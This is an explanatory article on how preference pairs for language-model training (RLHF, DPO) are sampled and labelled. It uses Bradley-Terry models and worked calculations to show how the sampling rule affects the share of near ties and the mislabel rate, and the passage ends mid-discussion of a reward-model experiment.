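# How the sampling of response pairs determines the share of hard-to-judge preference comparisons

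## How preference comparisons are collected and used in training

A preference comparison records which of two responses to the same prompt an annotator judged better. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, collect these comparisons in large numbers and use them late in training. By then the model can continue almost any text, and it can follow instructions because developers have trained it to imitate example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then makes better answers more likely and worse ones less likely. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one, and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, counts this among the main reasons the method works. The procedure usually goes by the same name as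 the book, often shortened to RLHF, although the feedback now frequently comes from other models and some versions involve no reinforcement learning.

### Two responses to one prompt

Given a prompt such as "Why do some leaves turn red in autumn?", a language model assigns a probability to every possible response rather than storing one answer. Researchers call a model viewed this way a policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and denote it π. The probability of response y given prompt x is π(y | x).

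A program generates a response by sampling from this distribution one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Two runs on the same prompt will therefore usually produce different responses. One might explain that the green pigment breaks down while the leaf produces red pigments. The other might give much the same account but make the common mistake of naming frost as the cause.

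A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters at each step. The program divides every logit z by the temperature T before applying softmax, as Kong and Lin (2026), in *Read the Room Before Your Model Generates*, set out:

probability of token v = exp(z(v) / T) / sum over all tokens u of exp(z(u) / T)

Suppose there are only three possible tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1 their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. The first token's probability rises to 87% at temperature 0.5 and falls to 51% at 2. At temperature 0 the program always picks the token with the highest logit, as *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) notes, so two runs would produce the same text and an annotator would have nothing to compare. Lambert gives 0.7 to 1.0 as common values for rejection sampling, a related technique in which a model writes many answers and developers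 train it on the best. Temperature affects the quality of responses as well as their variety. When Kong and Lin ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of a fixed competitor, it won about 26% of comparisons at temperature 0.7 and 9% at 1.5.

*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) describes the common routine, in which developers sample a handful of responses to each prompt and annotators label either one pair or every possible pair (six pairs for four responses). Because generating text is cheap compared with human labelling, developers can also sample many more responses than anyone will read and choose which pairs to have labelled.

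### The annotator and the label

Each pair is labelled by a person, a second language model, or a reward model. A person reads both responses under written instructions and picks one, often on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers usually reduce the answer to a plain choice before training. A second language model can do the same job when prompted to act as a judge. A reward model is a network that gives each response a numerical score, and the response with the higher score is labelled as preferred.

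Cost explains much of the shift from human to AI judges. Lambert puts the 2026 cost of one human comparison at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, and the cost of a judgment from a leading language model at less than a cent. As a rule of thumb, Lambert considers human labels noisy but not very biased, and AI labels consistent but systematically biased, for example toward longer answers or the judge's own style.

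These labels record judgments rather than objective facts. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes them as judgments that people make under instructions and time pressure, and points out that two reasonable annotators may disagree and that a confident wrong answer may win. The winning response only has to be judged better than the other response in the pair, so it may not be correct.

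The standard way to describe such judgments mathematically is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden reward r, a number for how good it is, and that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through one half when d is 0.

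| Reward difference, r(A) − r(B) | Odds on A | Label goes to A | Label goes to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% | 12% |

The label is therefore random, with probabilities that depend on the difference in reward between the two responses. If A's reward is higher by 1, the annotator still picks B in 27 cases out of 100. A dataset's mislabel rate is the share of its pairs in which the worse response is marked as better. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt would change nothing in the table, because only the differences matter.

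### Training a reward model

One use for labelled pairs is to train a reward model. The developer takes a language model, adds a small output layer that produces a single number, and adjusts the network until its numbers fit the labels. For each pair, with y⁺ the response that the annotator preferred and y⁻ the other, training reduces the loss

−log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻))

which is small when the preferred response scores well above its rival. A lead of 2 gives a loss of 0.13, equal scores give 0.69, and a deficit of 2 gives 2.13.

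The reward model then replaces the annotator. In classical RLHF, the policy generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm raises the probability of those that score well. A penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy's starting point. Without this penalty, the policy could start producing kinds of text that the reward model no longer scores accurately.

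### Training the policy directly

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the known solution to the problem that classical RLHF sets. For a given reward r, the policy that best trades reward against the penalty is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here π₀ is the reference model, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

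r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) would be hopeless to compute, since it is a sum over every possible response. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of one response from that of another, and the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference. Putting that difference into the reward model's loss yields the DPO loss:

−log σ( β log(π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − β log(π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)) )

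The first logarithm measures how far training has raised or lowered the probability of the preferred response, compared with the reference model. The second does the same for the other response. The smaller the coefficient β, the further the policy must move from the reference model to produce a given difference in reward. The expression inside the outer brackets is the implicit margin, which is the preferred response's reward minus the other response's reward, as implied by the policy's probabilities. The logistic function turns this margin into a probability of the annotator's choice, and the negative logarithm makes the loss fall as that probability rises.

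At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the preferred response by 4 and lowers that of the rejected response by 6, the margin becomes 0.1 × (4 + 6) = 1 and the loss falls to 0.31. The margin is the same if the log-probability of the preferred response falls by 2 and that of the rejected response falls by 12. Lambert reports that in practice both responses often become less likely, the rejected one more so.

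Rafailov and colleagues also showed that each pair's contribution to the gradient is proportional to σ(−margin). This factor is 0.5 at the start of training, 0.27 once the policy agrees with the label by a margin of 1, and 0.73 if it disagrees by the same margin. Training therefore gives more weight to pairs on which the policy and the label disagree. This is sensible when the label is right, but it gives a wrong label extra weight when the policy had the order right. The loss also cannot adjust for close calls, because a plain label does not record whether the annotator found the choice obvious or was nearly guessing.

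### On-policy, off-policy and same-source pairs

In the pipeline that Rafailov and colleagues describe, both responses in a pair come from the supervised model that DPO is about to train. Such a pair is on-policy, meaning that the policy in training, or a very recent version of it, generated both responses. A pair is off-policy if at least one response came from any other source. Lambert notes that people who work with preference data use "on-policy" more loosely than reinforcement-learning theorists do. They apply it to data from the current family of models, or to a large pool that includes some responses from the model in training. Under the strict definition, most pairs from such a pool are off-policy.

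"Offline" means that the dataset stays fixed during training, which is different from "off-policy". The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the two terms. An offline dataset may begin as on-policy, if the starting model wrote the responses, and become off-policy as training changes the model.

A same-source pair consists of two responses drawn from one model with the same prompt and setting, whether or not that model is the one being trained. In *DCRM*, Huang and Goyal (2025) trained two of Meta's LLaMA models on pairs in which both responses were generated by Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT, so the pairs were same-source and off-policy. For other pairs, they took one response from Gemma and one from Mistral-7B-Instruct, which made those pairs off-policy with two sources.

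On-policy pairs can also have two sources. In one experiment in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), the preferred response in each cycle came from the latest version of the model and the rejected response came from the previous version. Drawing both responses from a single policy at different temperatures would have a similar effect.

In that experiment, no annotator read the pairs. The newer model's response counted as preferred because of where it came from, a practice known as labelling by source. Larger projects do this too. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes training on pairs that set a response from Qwen3-32B, a capable model from Alibaba, against one from Qwen3-0.6B, a much weaker model in the same family. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes combining strong-against-weak pairs like these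 with pairs judged by a GPT model.

### A round of iterative DPO

Iterative DPO keeps the pairs close to the policy by making new ones as training goes on. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, describe the usual procedure. Before the first round, the developers fit a reward model to an existing set of labelled pairs. Each round then runs as follows:

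1. The developers take a batch of prompts, normally ones that no earlier round has used.
2. The current policy writes several responses to each prompt.
3. The reward model scores the responses, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones form the pair for that prompt.
4. DPO trains the policy on these pairs.
5. The updated policy goes into the next round and writes the next batch of responses.

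Two or three rounds of training are typical. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) reports three rounds with Llama-3.2-3B, using a much larger reward model, UltraRM-13B, as the annotator. The reference model may change between rounds. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), the model from the first round generated the pairs for the second round and served as the reference model in that round.

Zhang and colleagues compared three rounds of this procedure with ordinary DPO on two small models, starting both methods from the same labelled pairs. The iterative version performed better on both models. They accept the usual explanation, that a policy learns more from its own responses, as part of the reason, but they attribute much of the advantage to the reward model, which judged new responses more accurately than the DPO-trained policy's implicit rewards did. The benefit of new pairs therefore depends on how accurately they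 can be labelled.

How hard a pair is to label depends on the two responses. Two responses sampled from one policy at the same temperature may differ in little more than wording, which puts them near the top row of the Bradley-Terry table, where the label is close to random. A response from Qwen3-32B paired with one from Qwen3-0.6B should fall much further down the table. How the developer produces the responses therefore partly determines how many labels will be wrong.

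## What makes a comparison hard to judge

A comparison is hard to judge when the two responses are almost equal in quality, but annotators also make mistakes and disagree about pairs in which one response is clearly better. Developers can often widen the difference in quality by sampling the responses differently. This will not help an annotator who lacks the knowledge to spot a factual error, or resolve disagreements between annotators who prefer long answers and those who prefer short ones.

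### Quality gap, near tie and mislabel rate

Suppose that each response y to a prompt x has a true quality r(x, y), the hidden reward of the Bradley-Terry model. The quality gap of a pair is the absolute difference

Δ = |r(x, A) − r(x, B)|

Δ is unobservable because r is. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) assume only that an annotator picks the better response with a probability that lies between one half and 1 and rises with Δ. The Bradley-Terry model satisfies this assumption, as does Thurstone's 1927 model, which uses a normal curve instead of a logistic one.

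Sun and colleagues also multiply the gap by a coefficient for the annotator's ability. Writing s for the inverse of that coefficient gives

P(label is right) = σ(Δ / s)

where s is the size of the annotator's error, measured in the same units as quality. A careless annotator has a large s. The prompt can matter too: Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, let the error vary from prompt to prompt, since an unclear request makes any choice between answers less certain. They point out that plain labels depend only on the ratio Δ / s. Doubling both numbers leaves every probability unchanged, so the labels cannot distinguish a small gap that annotators see clearly from a large gap that they see poorly.

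A near tie is a pair whose gap is small compared with s, though there is no standard cutoff. An annotator is right 73% of the time when the gap equals s, 62% when it is half of s, and 52% when it is a tenth of s. Because s can differ between annotators, some may find a pair easy to judge even when it is a near tie for others.

The annotator mislabels a pair with gap Δ with probability σ(−Δ / s), which never exceeds one half. The expected mislabel rate of a dataset is the average of this probability over its pairs. If half the pairs have a gap of 0.2s and half have a gap of 3s, the annotator mislabels 45% of the close pairs and 5% of the others, so the overall rate is 25%, and nine in ten of the wrong labels are on close pairs. If the gap is zero, neither response is worse, so neither label is wrong.

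### Pairs that resemble near ties

Two responses can have nearly the same wording but differ greatly in quality. For example, two explanations of why leaves turn red might match word for word, except that one names frost as the cause. That difference matters a lot to a reader who wants a correct answer, but an annotator who skims may miss it, which raises s without changing Δ. Measures of textual similarity are therefore poor at detecting near ties. Similarity of meaning is also hard to judge. When annotators rated how alike pairs of responses were for *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), their ratings correlated with each other at 0.69 for form but only 0.45 for meaning.

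Annotators can also disagree because their tastes differ. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response lists factors to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. An annotator who values thoroughness would find the first response much better, and one who values brevity would find the second much better. Each would probably make the same choice a week later, but no single quality gap describes this pair for all annotators.

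Some differences take expertise to see. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compares how experts and crowdworkers read supportive conversations. Where the typical expert found a reply dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought it validated the other person's emotions or showed understanding in 48% of the conversations. No two experts disagreed in that way. A single careless crowdworker is enough for a conversation to count, but the contrast with the experts is still large. Many crowdworkers would therefore find it hard to see the difference between such a reply and a caring one, even though experts would find it wide. An annotator with a settled misconception can be wrong more than half of the time, which the formula above does not allow.

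Finally, two answers may be good in different ways. Suppose that one program runs faster and another is easier to maintain, and each leads by 4 points on its own strength. If speed and ease of maintenance count equally, the overall gap is 0 and the pair is a true near tie. If speed has a weight of 0.7 and ease of maintenance 0.3, the faster program leads by 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 4 = 1.6. This comparison is hard because nobody has told the annotator how to weigh the two qualities, and clearer instructions could make it easy.

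Repeated labels would separate many of these cases:

| Pair | Quality gap | One annotator, asked twice | Two annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near tie | Small compared with s | Often changes sides | Often disagree |
| Similar wording, one factual error | Large | Repeats the choice after careful reading | Agree if both notice the error |
| Split in taste | Large for each person, in opposite directions | Repeats the choice | Disagree if their tastes differ |
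| Difference that takes expertise | Large | A novice may repeat a wrong choice | Experts agree, novices may not |
| Different strengths | Depends on the weights | Changes sides if unsure of the weights | Disagree if they use different weights |

### What "mislabelled" means without a true order

Datasets rarely contain such repeats. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that when a large group of anonymous annotators splits evenly over a pair, with no option to call a tie, the split is consistent with three situations. Every annotator may be wavering, half may firmly prefer one response and half the other, or everyone may consider the responses tied and pick one only because they have to.

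Asking the same annotators to judge a pair again reveals whether they fall into camps that firmly prefer opposite responses. With two equal camps, different annotators disagree half of the time, but no annotator contradicts their own earlier choice. If every annotator instead wavers evenly between the responses, both rates are 50%. Saravanan and colleagues show that, in general, the difference between the two rates is half the variance in annotators' stable leanings. On their scale, a firm preference for one response counts as +1 and a firm preference for the other as −1. Allowing annotators to abstain reveals hidden ties, which repeated judgments do not, because a person who sees a tie may also pick at random each time.

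A pair can be "mislabelled" in the ordinary sense only if its two responses have a true order. When people hold firm and opposite views, a label can accurately record the annotator's preference and still be wrong by an outside standard, such as the majority view or the developer's written guidelines. If 60% of users prefer the short answer about necklaces and the developer treats the majority as correct, a representative group of annotators who make no mistakes will still mislabel that pair 40% of the time, and more careful annotation would not lower that rate. In a hidden tie, either label is misleading because it records a preference that nobody has. The mislabel rate for pairs without a true order is undefined until someone chooses a standard, so two teams could report different rates for the same data.

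Zhang and colleagues found such divided pairs to be common in two datasets. Annotators preferred opposite responses in 39% of the roughly 10,000 pairs in MultiPref, each judged by four people, and in 24% of the 12,000 pairs in an unfiltered version of NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, each judged by three to five. The researchers then read samples of the divided pairs to find out why annotators disagreed. The most frequent cause was length, at 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, while errors in a response contributed to 14% and 24%. They conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than mistakes by annotators.

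That conclusion probably understates the role of near ties, because the researchers had excluded pairs on which every annotator called a tie or expressed only a slight preference, where near ties should be most common. Each annotator also judged a pair only once, so picking the longer answer on a whim looks the same in these data as a lasting preference for long answers.

### Substitutes for the quality gap

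Researchers cannot measure the gap itself, so they use quantities they can record. The most direct is a graded label, in which annotators say how much better the preferred response is. But the label measures the strength of one person's preference, and a strong preference doesn't always mean that others would agree. Zhang and colleagues report that annotators strongly preferred opposite responses in 11% of comparisons in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2. A single "much better" label would make any of these comparisons look easy.

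The score margin, which is the difference between the scores that a reward model or an AI judge gives two responses, can be wide even when people disagree about which response is better. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict HelpSteer2's five-point helpfulness scores, using labels that combined all the annotators' ratings. Its average margin was 1.57 points on pairs where annotators agreed on a preference, 1.34 where they had strong preferences in both directions, and 0.86 where most of them saw a tie. Reward models can also give confident scores to agreed ties. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a large public reward model, gave the higher-scoring response an average 76% chance of winning on MultiPref pairs that most annotators had called ties, compared with 84% on pairs with an agreed winner. A developer who used these scores to find hard comparisons would miss many of them.

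Reward models can also differ on which pairs are hard to judge. *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) examined pairs made from the highest- and lowest-scoring of several responses. Some pairs with a wide margin under one reward model were ambiguous under another, although the two models performed about equally well on a standard benchmark.

Implicit margins are computed from the policy's probabilities, and they often disagree with score margins. On UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, Deng and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the two. Some pairs with large positive implicit margins had strongly negative score margins, so the two measures ranked the responses in opposite orders. Implicit margins from two Llama models of different sizes matched each other well, but both models were trained on the same kind of data by the same method, so they could easily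 share mistakes. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a pair from Anthropic's helpfulness data that had one of the largest implicit margins but looked almost as if its labels had been swapped.

Length is one reason for the mismatch. DPO adds up log-probability changes over every token in a response, so the number of tokens can affect the margin, as Khorasani and colleagues note. The margin also depends on the formula used, so the same policy can assign two different implicit margins to one pair. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) considers both DPO's implicit reward and that of SimPO, a related method that averages over tokens and drops the reference model. Finally, a model that orders responses well may not measure the distance between them well. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*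 (2025) tested several DPO variants, and the one that predicted preferred responses most accurately was not the one whose implicit margins best tracked differences in UltraFeedback scores.

Agreement between annotators can be measured without a model, but it is not the same as accuracy. If two annotators independently pick the better response with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is only 61% when p is 73%. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts labelled each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed on 71.4% of pairs. That would imply a mislabel rate of 17% if every pair were equally hard, or 29% if some pairs were obvious and the rest were coin flips. The paper treats 71.4% as a practical upper limit for models trained on these labels. But if every pair were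 equally hard, a model that always chose the better report would match a single expert's label 83% of the time.

Agreement also depends on which answers annotators are allowed to give. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators compared 120 pairs and could call a tie. In 63% of their disagreements, one annotator called a tie and another chose a side. Two people who disagree in this way may see almost the same small difference between the responses.

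When pairs are sorted by disagreement, some also end up in the disputed group because the ratings happened to differ. Agreement among those same raters is therefore low in that group partly by construction. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) examines human ratings of code and of text about code. On disputed code summaries, even a human rater left out of the sorting appeared to outperform the raters included in it. A fair test sorts the items with one set of annotators and measures agreement with another.

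### How reliability changes with the gap

The best-known figures come from Llama 2, a family of open models that Meta released in 2023. Annotators chose between two responses and said how much better their choice was. Meta then measured how often its reward models picked the same response as the annotator on pairs kept out of training.

| Grade the annotator gave | Helpfulness reward model on helpfulness pairs | Safety reward model on safety pairs |
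|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

In the bottom row, the reward models did little better than chance. Some of the decline must come from noisier labels and some from the models' difficulty with similar responses, but these figures cannot separate the two. A match rate of 54.7% would arise if the annotator and the reward model each independently picked the better response 65% of the time, or if a perfect reward model faced labels that were right 54.7% of the time. The mislabel rate in the lowest grade could therefore be 35% or 45%.

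Khorasani and colleagues examined the question without a reward model by comparing annotators with one another. They used HelpSteer3, a later NVIDIA dataset in which annotators grade the strength of each preference from 1 to 3. For every pair with at least three judgments, they hid one judgment and kept the case only if all the remaining annotators favoured the same response. They then averaged the remaining annotators' grades and checked whether the hidden annotator agreed with them.

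| Average strength of the other annotators' preferences | Hidden judgments | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

The difference between the weakest and strongest groups is 3.65 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 3.0 to 4.3. This is much smaller than Llama 2's 26 points, partly because of how the audit selects cases. It requires the other annotators to agree, which excludes many of the judgments that would show a divided pair. When two of three annotators favour A and one favours B, hiding either of the first two leaves a split, so the audit drops the case. It keeps the case only when the dissenter is hidden, because the remaining two agree. A divided pair therefore contributes one judgment to the table, compared with three for a unanimous pair.

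Selection within the audit cannot fully explain these results. The table implies that 118 of the 2,467 pairs, fewer than 5%, had a dissenting judgment (one each), whereas the three experts who judged research reports were not unanimous on 42%. NVIDIA may have removed most of the disagreement before publishing the data. Zhang and colleagues note that the public release of HelpSteer2 left out samples with high disagreement, and a similar step for HelpSteer3 would explain both the high agreement and the two figures of exactly 100%. If, for instance, the release kept only judgments within two points of one another on a scale from −3 to 3, a judgment of −1 could appear beside two of +1, but never beside +2 or +3. Every dissent would then automatically fall in the weakest group.

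All 118 dissents fell in that group, so the grades carry some information about reliability even if a filter exaggerated the pattern. The audit is a poor measure of how often annotators disagree in uncleaned data.

People's agreement with their own earlier choices suggests much more noise. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to one of their own past ChatGPT queries. The same model wrote both, once with access to facts about the participant and once without. Ten participants judged some of the pairs again three days later, without seeing their first choices:

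| First judgment | Same response preferred again |
|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

The direction matches the other evidence, but the sample is very small. If the 75 comparisons are treated as independent, the 15-point difference has a margin of error of about 22 points, so it could be due to chance. Moving from "slightly better" to "about the same" also counted as inconsistent, so the lower figure looks somewhat worse than it would if only changes of sides counted. Still, large differences between two texts evidently do not guarantee a stable preference. Overall, about a third of the choices did not recur, even though participants were judging answers to their own questions and the researchers had picked pairs that differed substantially in content.

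### Where AI judges lose accuracy

Labels from AI judges follow a similar pattern. The clearest test comes from a field where the true gap can be measured. *Scientific Discovery under Validation Congestion via Multi-Fidelity Pairwise Rankings* (2026) reports a test in which Claude Opus 5.5, a recent Anthropic model, compared scientific candidates with known property values. The model was close to chance when the values were similar and right about 65% of the time when they were furthest apart. Accuracy rose with the gap but stayed modest, presumably because even widely separated candidates were hard for the model to compare. Chat responses may well be easier for it to judge.

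For ordinary chat, researchers usually have to rely on the gap between two models' average popularity. In *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared rankings by AI judges with those from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous models' answers. The rankings agreed closely across a wide range of models, but agreement fell sharply among models of similar strength. They had already excluded pairs of models whose human ratings were too close to separate statistically, so the AI judges were failing to detect differences that thousands of human votes could establish.

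In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026), five AI judges re-judged 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons. Their agreement with individual votes was low, with a median Cohen's kappa of 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some judges agreed with the voters more when results were averaged for each pair of models. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each named the same overall winner as the voters for 22 of the 23 pairs with a clear human favourite. Three smaller judges from different companies all contradicted the voter in 15.8% of the comparisons where all three picked a side, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. This happened less often when voters had a stronger overall preference between the two models.

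Noisy human votes would explain these results well, because when a voter makes a mistake, every competent judge appears wrong. The judges could also share a bias, and Han and Kim stress that one vote per comparison is not enough to tell the two explanations apart. The quality gap between two models is only a rough guide to the gap between their responses, since a strong model and a weak one may answer an easy question equally well.

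On close pairs, AI judges can be consistent without having a good reason for their choice. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two older, small OpenAI models to judge 29 deliberately close pairs 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the model's own majority choice, but this rate varied widely between pairs. Each judge gave the same verdict all 50 times on at least eight pairs, and went against its majority choice more than 20% of the time on eight others. When the judges scored the responses separately, the two responses in a pair differed by less than 0.4 points out of 10 on average. A consistent verdict on such a pair may reflect a fixed habit, such as favouring a certain style. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) notes that AI judges' tendency to favour a response because of its position is also strongest on close pairs. Repeating the question averages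 out random variation but does not remove such habits.

The pairs that are hard for people to judge may differ from those that are hard for AI judges. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) examined ratings of 1,600 summaries and separated the quality of each summary from how hard it was to rate. Human and AI estimates had a correlation of 0.37 for quality but close to zero for difficulty, even with the smallest AI judges excluded. The study used ratings of single texts, so the result may not fully apply to comparisons. If it does, a developer who removes the pairs that are hard for AI judges will leave many that are hard for people.

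## How the choice of sampling rule sets the share of near ties

The share of near ties in a dataset depends on how much the responses to a prompt vary in quality and on how precisely annotators judge them. If response quality and annotator error are both normally distributed, we can calculate how much a sampling rule can change that share and how many wrong labels result.

### Two responses from one policy

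Suppose the quality r of a policy's responses to one prompt follows a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation w, called the policy's spread on that prompt. A developer draws responses A and B independently. The signed difference D = r(A) − r(B) has mean m − m = 0. Variances of independent quantities add, so D has variance w² + w² = 2w² and standard deviation w√2. The quality gap is the absolute value of D. It doesn't depend on m, so an excellent policy and a poor one with equal spreads produce equally large gaps on average.

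The annotator perceives D + E, where E is a normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation t, and picks A if the sum is positive. The standard deviation t plays the same role as s in the logistic formula for annotator error, and s = 1 corresponds to t of about 1.8.

For this calculation, a near tie is a pair with a gap below t/2, where the annotator picks the better response at most 69% of the time. Writing Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z,

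share of near ties = P(|D| < t/2) = 2Φ(t / (2w√2)) − 1

A label is wrong when D and D + E have opposite signs. To find how often this happens, divide D by w√2 and E by t, which gives two independent standard normal variables, and treat them as the horizontal and vertical coordinates of a point. Such a point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The wrong labels fill two opposite wedges, each with an angle of arctan(t / (w√2)), out of a full circle of 2π. Therefore

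mislabel rate = arctan(t / (w√2)) / π

The rate approaches 50% as the spread shrinks to nothing and 0% as the spread becomes very large.

Sun and colleagues work through the same case with a logistic annotator. When w equals s, their formula gives 27.5% wrong labels, and the normal version gives 28.9%, so the choice of curve makes little difference. (They print 67.5% correct labels for this case instead of 72.5%. The printed figure fits a gap variance of w², but their own formula has 2w².)

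### Three worked cases

Set t = 1, so that a near tie is any pair with a gap under 0.5.

When both responses come from one policy with a spread of 1, the standard deviation of D is 1.414. The share of near ties is 2Φ(0.5 / 1.414) − 1 = 2Φ(0.354) − 1, or 27.6%. The mislabel rate is arctan(1 / 1.414), which is 35.3 degrees, divided by 180 degrees, or 19.6%.

When pairs are sampled from one policy with a spread of 0.3, the standard deviation of D falls to 0.424. The share of near ties is 2Φ(1.179) − 1, or 76.1%. The angle is 67.0 degrees, and the mislabel rate is 37.2%.

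When one response comes from each of two models with a spread of 1 and means that differ by 2, D has mean 2 and standard deviation 1.414. The share of near ties is Φ((0.5 − 2) / 1.414) − Φ((−0.5 − 2) / 1.414) = 0.1444 − 0.0386, or 10.6%. The wedge argument no longer applies because D is not centred on zero. Averaging the annotator's chance of error, Φ(−|D|), over the distribution of D gives a mislabel rate of 9.1%.

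| Sampling rule | Near ties | Mislabel rate, all pairs | Mislabel rate, near ties | Mislabel rate, other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One policy, spread 1 | 28% | 20% | 40% | 12% |
| One policy, spread 0.3 | 76% | 37% | 41% | 24% |
| Two models, spread 1, means 2 apart | 11% | 9% | 40% | 5% |

Annotators mislabel about 40% of near ties under all three sampling rules. The rules differ in how many near ties annotators see and in how wide the gaps are between responses in the remaining pairs.

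In the two-model case, labelling by source means always preferring the stronger model's response. This label is wrong when the weaker model produces the better response, which has probability Φ(−2 / 1.414), or 7.9%. The annotator's error rate is slightly higher, at 9.1%. An annotator with half the error would mislabel only about 4% of these pairs, fewer than labelling by source.

Pairing responses from two models does little to reduce the share of near ties unless the models' means are far apart relative to the spread. If the means differ by 0.5 instead of 2, near ties make up 26% of pairs, barely fewer than with one policy. A difference of 1 brings the share down to 22%. Whether changing the source of responses moves the mean that far depends on the task. *p1* (2026) compares how much rewards vary when a developer changes the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's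 request) with how much they vary when the developer resamples responses. Changing the system prompt had a much larger effect on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, while resampling had a larger effect on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. A developer who pairs responses written under two system prompts should therefore expect wider gaps on tasks like IFBench than on tasks like AIME.

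A single policy can also produce wide gaps if the developer draws many responses and pairs the best with the worst. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) treats the ordinary random pair as the two-candidate case of this method.

### A shrinking spread and a growing annotator error

Both formulas for a single policy depend only on the ratio t/w. Starting from w = 1 and t = 1, halving the spread therefore has the same effect as doubling the annotator's error. After either change, 52% of pairs are near ties and annotators mislabel 30% of pairs. We cannot tell from plain labels which of the two has changed, just as we cannot separate the gap from the error for a single pair.

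Having annotators judge a fixed set of old pairs again can help to tell the causes apart. The quality gaps in those pairs cannot change, so if annotators become less consistent on them, the annotators' error has grown. If annotators are as consistent as before on the old pairs but disagree more on new ones, the spread in quality may have shrunk, or the new responses may be harder to evaluate, perhaps because they are longer or more technical. To help decide between these two explanations, experts with plenty of time could grade a sample of the new pairs. If they also find little difference between the responses, a smaller spread is the likelier cause.

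The two causes need different remedies. A developer can widen a narrow spread by changing how the responses are produced. Adding annotators instead is expensive. Averaging the impressions of k annotators with independent errors divides t by √k, so a developer with a spread of 0.3 would need about 11 annotators per pair to match the 20% mislabel rate that one annotator achieves with a spread of 1. When the problem is the annotator's error, clearer instructions, more expertise or more time can reduce it without changing the responses. Widening the spread would also lower the mislabel rate, but mostly by giving annotators easier pairs, and they would still be unable to judge fine differences.

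In an experiment in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), annotator error changes while the spread stays fixed. The researchers treated the scores of ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the true quality and trained other reward models to reproduce its preferences. They tested these models on pairs of responses from one policy, the small open model Pythia-2.8B.

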